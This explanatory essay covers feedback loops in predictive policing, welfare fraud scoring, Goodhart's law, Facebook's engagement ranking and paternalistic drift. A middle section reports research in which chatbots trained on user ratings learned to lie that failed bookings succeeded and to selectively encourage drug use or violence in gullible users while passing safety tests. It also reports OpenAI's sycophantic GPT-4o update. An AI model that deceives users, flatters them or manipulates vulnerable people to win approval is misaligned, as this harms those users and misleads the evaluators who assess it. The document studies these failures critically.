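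Suppose 10% of benefit claims contain errors in both the north and the south of a city. The benefits office can check 1,000 claims a month and happens to start with 600 in the north and 400 in the south, so it finds 60 errors in the north and 40 in the south. If it then divides each month's checks in proportion to the errors found the month before, the split stays at 60/40. The records will always contain 50% more errors from the north, although claims there are no more likely to contain errors than claims in the south.

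An office that wants to concentrate on problem areas may give the district with the most errors found more than a proportional share of checks. If it allocates checks in proportion to the square of the errors found in each district, the north's next share is 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69.2%.

| Month | North's share if checks follow errors found | North's share if checks follow the square of errors found |
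|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 96.2% |

A rule that sent every check to the district with the most errors found would abandon the south in the second month.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same problem for police patrols, where the crimes that officers discover determine where the software sends them next. The model includes chance and accumulates records over time. When two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance, so the software never detects that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

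The proportional rule has the same flaw in the benefits example. If the south's true error rate were 11% and the north's 10%, the south would receive more checks than the north within five months and about 90% of all checks after 28 months. A split that matched the true rates would give the south 52%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Patrols that matched the estimated rates would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first of two areas, but the simulated system ended up sending them there all the time. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The simulations show what happens if police follow the software's rule, but a real police force may not follow it so closely.

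### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city referred the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also disclosed much of the training data by mistake.

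The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and used 315 inputs. These included age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills, and caseworkers' opinions of people's attitude and appearance. It learned from roughly 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated and labelled as "fraud" or "no fraud", although the "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes.

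The city had picked some of these people at random and investigated others because of anonymous tips. Themed investigations had targeted particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and the model had selected other people. About half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, but when the city investigated people at random, it found some kind of violation in only about 21% of cases.

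Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means it found violations 50% more often, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule and the other two thirds had done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". That may be slightly harsh, but the model was weak for a tool that could lead to a search of someone's home.

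To find out what raised the scores, the journalists changed one characteristic for everyone in the data and kept the rest the same. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as when they set it to good. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Younger people, parents and people with money problems also scored higher. The profile of a migrant mother, which combined several of these traits, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as the opposite profile.

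These figures describe how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others. Lighthouse Reports could not test that because Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels. The city's internal tests also found bias, and changing the model's inputs four times did not remove it. The city suspended the model in 2021, two years after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal drew attention to the government's treatment of parents on benefits.

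Rotterdam had a feedback loop, because the city retrained the model every year and confirmed that the training data included cases the model had selected. The claim that this loop made the model more biased over time is only an inference. The gap between 50% and 21% shows that the training data were unrepresentative, but tips and themed investigations could have caused it even if the model had never selected anyone. To detect a worsening bias, researchers would have to run each year's model on the same group of people and compare the scores, but Lighthouse Reports analysed only the model from 2020 and 2021.

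One of its findings even fits poorly with a runaway loop. Young people scored high, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. If earlier versions had kept sending investigators to young people, the data should have contained many more people of that age. It seems more likely that the model had too few examples of young people to score them accurately.

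Evidence from other countries is thinner. In Denmark, a national data-mining unit scores benefit recipients, but Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases the unit flags, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). If the unit trained its models on the results of these investigations, the models would learn from people whom software had flagged and officials had then chosen to investigate. The results would not show how many of the other 87% of flagged cases were fraudulent. The Danish figure shows how selective such data can be, but it doesn't show that feedback has made the scoring worse.

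### Random checks and other remedies

The office with two districts could divide the errors it finds in each district by the number of checks there. This gives 60/600 in the north and 40/400 in the south, or 10% in both. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction, which gives less weight to discoveries in areas that officers visit often. In their simulations, the patrols then approached the true split. But the correction assumes that a check is equally likely to find an error in either district. It also works badly once the split is extreme. With 96% of the checks in the north, the south would get only 38 a month. Those would find about four errors, so the south's estimated rate could easily be anywhere from almost 0% to 20%.

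A more reliable remedy is to make some checks at random. Suppose the office picks 100 of its 1,000 monthly checks this way, split evenly between the two districts. It needs about 384 checks to estimate a district's error rate to within three percentage points, so it would have estimates that precise for both districts after about eight months. The office can also use the random checks to test whether a model finds more errors than random selection does.

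Random checks put people under investigation without any grounds for suspicion. They also find fewer violations than checks chosen by a model, though the difference is small if the model is weak. On Rotterdam's figures, 100 random investigations would find about 21 violations and 100 chosen by the model would find about 32, so the city would find about 11 fewer for every 100 investigations it switched to random selection. Rotterdam already investigated some people at random. It could have recorded those results separately and used them to test each year's model, as well as adding them to the training data.

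In medicine, the equivalent is to hide a model's warnings for randomly chosen patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this allows accurate monitoring but may put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use a model or not, then comparing how patients fare. Such trials measure the outcome that matters, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

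Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend models that predict what will happen to a patient under each possible treatment. In the example with the 35% cut-off, such a model would predict a 40% chance of admission without help and 30% with it. Both predictions would remain true whatever the doctors decided, so the yearly alternation would stop. Estimating the two numbers is difficult. If doctors have helped every high-risk patient for years, the records contain no similar patients who went without help, so engineers need either randomised data or strong assumptions about confounding.

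Another approach is to keep ordinary predictions but ensure they match the results they cause. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this is always possible when predictions affect people's outcomes but not the characteristics the model uses as inputs. The predictions can be calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. This holds even when decisions depend on a cut-off, although the model may then have to choose some predictions at random.

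Perdomo also shows that calibrated predictions can be nearly useless. In his example, the true chance of an outcome is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it if the prediction is higher. A model that switches at random between 50% and a tiny amount more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for a fair coin toss. If a model always predicts 0%, the outcome happens 1% of the time, and if it always predicts 100%, the outcome happens 99% of the time, so either model has an error of only 0.01. If the outcome were recovery from loneliness, almost nobody would recover under the model that predicts 0%, and almost everyone would under the model that predicts 100%. A council that compared these two models only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that helped more residents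 recover.

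## When people and content adapt to the target

A council that judged its models by how many residents recovered, instead of by accuracy, would avoid this mistake. But some people would then benefit from raising whatever number it chose. Charities, volunteers and residents could learn what raises it, and the software could also raise it through shortcuts, so the number might improve even if people's lives didn't.

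In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, 2018). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know Goodhart's law as the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law is the similar claim that the more officials rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor.

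### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. Several can happen at once, and all of them could occur in the invented city.

Regressional failure is regression to the mean among options instead of people. The option with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose the city tests 20 texts. Their true effects on social contact vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each test has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. With bell curves,

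expected true effect = 1² / (1² + 2²) × measured effect

or a fifth of what the city measures. The winning text will typically appear to raise contact by about 4.2 points, but its true effect will average about 0.8. It is still the best text to send, as long as the council doesn't budget for 4.2.

With extremal failure, a pattern that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Suppose a resident's wellbeing depends on *x*, the number of days a week they have company:

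wellbeing = 4 + 0.8*x* − 0.1*x*²

If the city has data only on residents who have company three days a week or fewer, it will see wellbeing rise by about half a point with each extra day of company. A straight line through those data predicts a score of about 7.6 for someone with visitors every day. The true score is 4.7, the same as for someone with company once a week, because constant visitors are exhausting.

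Causal failure happens when whoever runs the system changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who alters her pupils' grades. The city's software might learn to send the monthly question just after a public holiday, when more residents report having company. This would improve the target metric without residents seeing their families more often.

Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If the city paid a charity for every resident who reported company on at least two days a week, the charity could split one long visit into two short ones on separate days. It would earn the money without breaking any rule, but the resident might prefer the long visit.

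In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how often that gap is very large. If very large gaps are extremely rare, the highest-scoring options still tend to be good, but if they are more common, the top scores may come mostly from the gap rather than from meeting the goal. Comment counts on social media probably belong in the more dangerous category, because most posts get a handful of comments while a few furious arguments get thousands, and software that searches for the most discussed posts will find those arguments.

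### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Facebook gave wellbeing as one of its reasons for choosing such a target. In *Hard Questions* (2017), Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. They wrote that people tend to feel worse when they passively scroll through others' posts, but can feel better when they actively exchange messages and comments with people they care about.

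The evidence Ginsberg and Burke cite was uneven. In one experiment, University of Michigan students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood that evening than students assigned to post or talk to friends. That is causal evidence, but only about a day's mood. In a study that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported less loneliness and depression, especially if the exchanges were with close friends. Broadcasting status updates had no such benefit. In another study, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. So the research linked better wellbeing to personal exchanges between friends, a much narrower category than activity in general.

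In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its news feed. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable.

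The *Wall Street Journal* later obtained internal documents about the change. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. The table applies these points to two invented posts, a photo of a woman's first walk after a hip operation and a demand to ban cyclists from the high street.

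| Interaction | Points each | Photo of the walk | Demand to ban cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 15 |
| Reactions | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 25 |
| **All interactions** | | **134** | **75** |
| **Total points** | | **290** | **940** |

The photo gets almost twice as many interactions but less than a third of the points. People can show they are pleased for someone with a single click, but they have to write a comment to disagree, and each reply can provoke another. Facebook also multiplied points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Even if everyone who responded to the photo was a friend and everyone arguing about cyclists was a stranger, friends' interactions would need to count more than three times as much as strangers' for the photo to score higher.

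Mosseri had promised to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. That rule might catch a post asking everyone who loves their mother to type "yes". It would be less useful against an argument about cyclists, because the people arguing mean what they write.

### How publishers and parties responded

Publishers noticed the effect within months. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading while posts about animals and self-care struggled. He cited the post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the change, but Facebook's own data scientists took his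 complaint seriously. They wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism.

The best-known example comes from an internal report of April 2019. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% after the change. The team said it had made the shift because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

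A party's estimate of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the exact size of the shift, and politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their nastiness. But the team was well placed to know about its own decisions, and admitting to them did it no credit. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by a private company that found a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. This is much weaker evidence about the ranking, because the period began with clashes over Catalan independence, before Facebook had changed the ranking.

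Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. According to the internal documents, the company feared that users might eventually leave. The change largely worked as a business decision. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and in tests the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The concern for wellbeing may still have been sincere, but the commercial motive gave Facebook a reason to keep the target even if it stopped serving wellbeing.

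Users benefited too. One memo recorded that they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and that posts from close connections were more trustworthy. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had declined in quality. The surveys measured something closer to the company's stated goal than the points did, and their results moved in the opposite direction.

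Staff proposed several fixes. One part of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced false content about civic matters and health, which is better causal evidence than the parties' complaints. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the target that the change was meant to correct.

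Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s account in September 2021. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades before the site existed. That is true, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower, that the ranking rewarded anger and publishers supplied more of it. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of selecting quotations to make complex questions look simple. He argued that a company may reasonably reject a researcher's idea if its drawbacks are too great, and that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research. He did not answer the specific findings about ranking. Clegg also wrote that researchers had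 not settled how social media affects wellbeing, while the spokesperson said research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative.

Later research has given only weak support to the idea that active use improves wellbeing. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022) reviewed 40 survey studies in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* and found that most did not support it. Godard and Holtzman (2024) combined 141 studies in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing, and social support outcomes?* and found mostly negligible links, although active users reported slightly higher wellbeing. Much of this research is correlational. "Active use" is also a broad category that includes both messaging a sister and insulting a stranger. Messages to close friends may well be good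 for people, but a system that counts comments does not measure those messages.

### Raising the score by changing the person

The points system changed what publishers posted. A system can also raise its score by changing the people whose responses it measures.

Imagine a feed with a user who clicks on 10 gardening posts a month. If the software showed her political arguments instead, she would click on only 6 in the first month. After that she would have acquired a taste for them and would click on 14 a month. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

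gardening = 10 / (1 − γ)

arguments = 6 + 14γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0, the software counts only this month's clicks and keeps showing her gardening. At 0.9, gardening is worth 100 and arguments are worth 132. Arguments are worth more whenever γ is above 0.5. The software can learn to change her tastes without being instructed to, if it tries some arguments, records the clicks and gives enough weight to later months. A system that maximised reported satisfaction could do something similar by encouraging people to expect less, since people adapt their preferences to poor conditions.

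*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then retrained it on these ratings and repeated the process with more users.

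In one setting the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist. When all of them rewarded the chatbot for approving of what they wanted to do, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

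Real people are rarely so uniform, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting. They made 98% of users independent people who rewarded sound advice and 2% gullible people who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups using what it knew about each person. It behaved well with the independent users but encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible ones. An example with invented approval rates shows why ratings can produce this result.

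| What the chatbot does | Approval from independent users (98%) | Approval from gullible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only gullible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A company that tracked overall approval would see a gain of about one percentage point. General safety tests might not reveal a problem either. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of flattery and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model.

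The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

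The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified encouraging gullible users by appealing to their wellbeing. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't establish what the model was trying to do. But it suggests that a system's stated concern for its users is poor evidence that it is helping them.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose to include gullible ones. The results therefore show what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are or whether they would give ratings like the simulated ones. The models are also old and small by current standards, although larger models in the same study, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too.

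### What real users reward

A milder form of the problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days after release.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals it used in training. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

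The tests before the launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether people like a chatbot can't show whether it flatters them too much. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the users' response. It has since said that it should have paid more attention to the testers, and that it would block future launches over such problems even when the metrics looked good. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

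*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) looked for a similar pattern in a much larger set of conversations. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could "disempower" a user, by which they mean leading the person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people appeared to send word for word.

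Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). A wellbeing system's conversations would mostly be about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such exchanges, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of risk and across topics. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice, or accepted its moral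 judgements, in ways that conflicted with their own values. In many of those conversations, users expressed regret.

People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study could not show how the same person would have rated a different answer. Some users may also have thought carefully about it and want to hand over certain decisions. Even so, the ratings come from real users and are consistent with the simulation. Training only to maximise them would probably produce more of these exchanges.

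Sharma and colleagues write that current methods of training chatbots often add artificial examples based on written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They also tested Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and rewards the chatbot accordingly during training. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts to provoke disempowering answers, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model was evidently better than raw ratings, which would have favoured such answers, but it did little to discourage them. This is a rough result about one company's system, since the prompts were artificial and the software that graded the answers was inconsistent.

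The share of rated conversations with a risk of disempowerment also rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. People may also have left fewer ratings about simple mistakes as chatbots made fewer of them, which would make the risky conversations a larger share of those rated.

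### Old preferences or new ones

Suppose the software does teach the gardener to enjoy political arguments. Her feed is now worse by the preferences she had at the start but better by her current ones, and she might give it a thumbs up.

The same two verdicts apply to a man in the invented city who dreads the lunch club, lets a volunteer talk him into going once and ends up loving it. Most people would be glad about the lunch club and uneasy about the feed, but neither the earlier nor the later preferences distinguish the two cases. If we always went by a person's earlier preferences, we would have to count much of education as a harm, along with any treatment that a patient resisted and was later grateful for, and if we always went by the later ones, we would have to approve of any manipulation thorough enough to make the person prefer the result.

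One possible answer is to consider how the change came about. The volunteer told the man what he was proposing, and the man could refuse. The gardener didn't know that anyone was changing her tastes, and she might object if she found out. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to software that makes thousands of small choices, none of which would look like persuasion to the person affected.

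Sharma and colleagues instead separate passing preferences from values, the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. If the gardener values patience and friendship, her new taste for arguments may conflict with both. But values can change too, and then the same puzzle applies to them. The researchers also acknowledge that a conversation usually doesn't reveal a person's values, which is why they mainly measured the risk of disempowerment.

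The Claude conversations suggest that if a company asked people later whether they regretted what happened, it would miss some of the worst cases. People who sent messages that Claude had drafted for a partner or relative often regretted it straight away, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But most people who had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them still believed them. Regret is a sign that influence has worn off, so a system that minimised regret could succeed by making its influence last.

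### The proposal to train chatbots for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues proposed an optional chatbot mode aimed at users' long-term wellbeing, in which users would choose the chatbot's role. A "concierge" would do as it was told, a "collaborator" would think a problem through with the user, and a "coach" would challenge them. If the chatbot disagreed with the user, it would have to explain why briefly, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. To find out whether the advice had helped, the company would contact consenting users days or weeks later and ask about things such as regret and progress towards their goals.

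Anderson and colleagues mainly argue that chatbots already influence how people live, and that current training steers this influence towards whatever pleases people immediately. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply is reasonable and earns a good rating, but weeks of them can stop the user from facing the truth, whereas a good friend would eventually say something. They also cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve, and other research in which flattering chatbots made users more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

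Anderson and colleagues answer several objections. They agree that most people want an assistant that does what they ask and doesn't moralise, and they would keep the ordinary mode for anyone who prefers it. Another objection is that developers could leave the training alone and adjust the product instead, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features would be working against a model that had learned to seek approval. That is plausible, although OpenAI did reduce its model's flattery in 2025 by changing the model's standing instructions while it prepared to restore the old version.

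The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI may disempower users if it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even with good intentions. A coach that challenged people only by appealing to their own stated goals would largely avoid this. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as wellbeing when the company trains the model. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also steer people. They want outsiders to be able to audit those choices.

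The new target would also be open to Goodhart's law. Follow-up surveys are slow, and the people who answer them may be the ones who are doing well. Anderson and colleagues therefore also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider another person's perspective. They say researchers would first have to check these signals against real outcomes. Even then, a chatbot could learn to produce the right phrases without giving better advice. The software that graded answers for Sharma and colleagues sometimes gave identical advice different grades depending on whether the chatbot had added something like "but you know best".

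Planning further ahead creates another risk. In the gardening example, the software started to change the user's tastes only when it gave enough weight to later months. Williams and colleagues note that other researchers expect manipulation to be worst in systems that plan over long periods. Williams and colleagues could not test this because training was too unstable when they tried to train chatbots over as many as ten steps. A chatbot rewarded for a user's satisfaction six months later could spend that time helping her, but it could also lower her expectations or make her fond of its company.

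Judging the chatbot by goals that users wrote down at the start would make this harder, but it would also count a user's sensible change of mind as a failure. Anderson and colleagues report no trial of a wellbeing mode, so nobody yet knows whether these problems would be worse than the ones it is meant to solve. A company could find out more by offering the mode to a random selection of volunteers and comparing how both groups sleep, work and get on with their friends.

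## How mild help can become pressure

The chatbot mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would start as mild help, because people would choose it and could overrule its advice. If users ignored the advice, a company might switch the mode on by default, then move the off switch into a submenu, then have the chatbot return to subjects they had dropped. A product manager could defend each change as a way to help more people.

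Paternalism means interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that forbids nothing and is easy to ignore, such as a reminder letter or a pension scheme that enrols employees but lets them leave. Economists and lawyers have long argued about whether governments that start with nudges end up using harsher measures. Closed loops make the question more pressing, because software can change an intervention every month without anyone discussing the change.

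### How to recognise drift

Paternalistic drift is a gradual move from mild help to stronger pressure that nobody decided on as a whole. The interventions become harder to refuse, cover more of people's lives or reach more people. The invented city could check its records for each of these changes. It could count the steps, minutes and money it takes a resident to refuse. It could list the subjects of its messages, which might be lunch clubs in the first year and diet, drinking and spending by the third. It could also count the people it contacts who never asked for help.

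An increase isn't necessarily bad, since a loneliness programme is supposed to reach lonely people. It counts as drift only if nobody decided to make it. If councillors vote to give cheaper bus passes only to residents who attend a lunch club, they have adopted a policy, perhaps a bad one, and residents know who is responsible. But if the programme reaches the same point through 40 software updates, each approved as a minor improvement, it has drifted. An auditor could look for a record that someone with authority compared the current programme with the original and accepted the difference.

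### The slippery-slope argument

In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman present the fullest case that mild paternalist policies make harsher ones more likely, though not inevitable. They describe several ways this could happen.

There is no sharp line between a nudge and a ban. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, measure freedom of choice by how burdensome it is to refuse. Their scale runs from walking past the fruit in a cafeteria to paying a fine for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. On this scale, there is always a slightly stronger policy that looks much like the current one. The first step also makes the next one easier. A government that already collects a $1 tax can collect $1.25 at almost no extra expense, and voters may take the existing tax as a sign that such taxes are acceptable.

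A scale like this would let policy slide in either direction, so Rizzo and Whitman also need reasons to expect more pressure instead of less. One reason is that a government that adopts a policy commits itself to a goal, and if it misses the goal, it has a reason to intervene again. People's reactions can make failure more likely. In one experiment Rizzo and Whitman cite, psychologists offered students a test of how well they think at night and paid half of them $20 to take it. The unpaid students rated the test as more important and volunteered to pay a larger penalty if they cancelled. If outside pressure replaces self-control in this way, a tax on fatty food will achieve less than its designers expect, and officials may raise it. People who eat better because of the tax may also exercise less, which gives officials a reason to intervene in exercise too.

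Another mechanism is simplification. Rizzo and Whitman quote a rule that other economists proposed for judging paternalist policies. If a share *p* of people make mistakes and would each gain *B* from a policy, while everyone else would lose *C*, the policy is worthwhile if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0

A policy that gave one person in ten £50 and cost the other nine £10 each would lose an average of £4 per person, so it would fail a rule that requires gains to exceed losses. Yet the economists who proposed that rule also wrote that a policy is probably beneficial as long as some people sometimes make mistakes. They corrected this in their next paragraph, but Rizzo and Whitman doubt that busy officials will be so careful.

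Groups that stand to gain can push in the same direction. When American health authorities lowered the threshold for being overweight to a body mass index of 25, they added almost 40 million people to the group at risk. They were following recommendations that drew on a report by a task force funded mainly by two makers of weight-loss drugs. A wellbeing system also has thresholds, and if the city raised its cutoff for isolation from one day of company a week to two, many more people would qualify for its attention.

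The reasons for a policy can also change after it is in place. Governments first banned smoking in public buildings mainly to protect bystanders. Researchers then found that the bans led smokers to smoke less, and campaigners began using this to argue for further bans, including on beaches, where smoke does little harm to others.

Finally, officials may have the same biases as the people they are trying to help. Shoppers choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one split about equally, but more pick the mid-range one if the shop also displays an expensive model. Rizzo and Whitman think the same preference for the middle can favor policies that look moderate. US regulators made airlines seat smokers separately in 1973, banned smoking on domestic flights of under two hours in 1988, extended the ban to all scheduled domestic flights in 1990 and added international flights in 2000. Once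 each rule was in force, it became the mild end of the range, so the next one looked moderate. Rizzo and Whitman call this the most tentative part of their argument, because nobody had tested whether such biases cause mild policies to lead to stricter ones.

Most of these mechanisms require politicians, campaigners or voters, but escalation after a missed goal requires only a goal and something that keeps trying to reach it.

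### Thaler's reply

Thaler answered the argument in an online debate at Cato Unbound, dismissing it as "slope-mongering" and asking for evidence that the slope exists. He pointed out that Prohibition was far harsher than any nudge, yet it did not lead to many other paternalist laws, and Americans repealed it after seeing it in action. He also objected to the smoking example, because most smoking laws protect other people and many smokers support them. He wanted governments to evaluate each proposal on its merits.

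Thaler added that some influence is unavoidable. Every November, staff at the University of Chicago choose their benefits for the next year, and some forget. The university has to do something for them, whether it renews last year's choice, cancels their cover or picks the cheapest plan. He argued that it might as well choose whatever would leave them best off. Rizzo and Whitman reply that an employer can instead follow what people customarily expect, without trying to improve anyone. That would often lead to the same default, but it would give the employer less reason to keep adjusting it.

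Prohibition shows that a country can reverse even a severe policy, but nobody could overlook that ban, and a gradual increase in pressure may not provoke the same reaction. The airline rules are a doubtful example of drift because a public body announced every step and people could object. They fit the definition only in the weaker sense that nobody in 1973 decided on the ban of 2000.

Judging each proposal on its merits works only if the judges consider everything that matters. In their earlier article *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo point out that the people who promise to stop at a sensible place may not make the later decisions. A new official will probably compare the next step with the current policy and may not know how the programme began.

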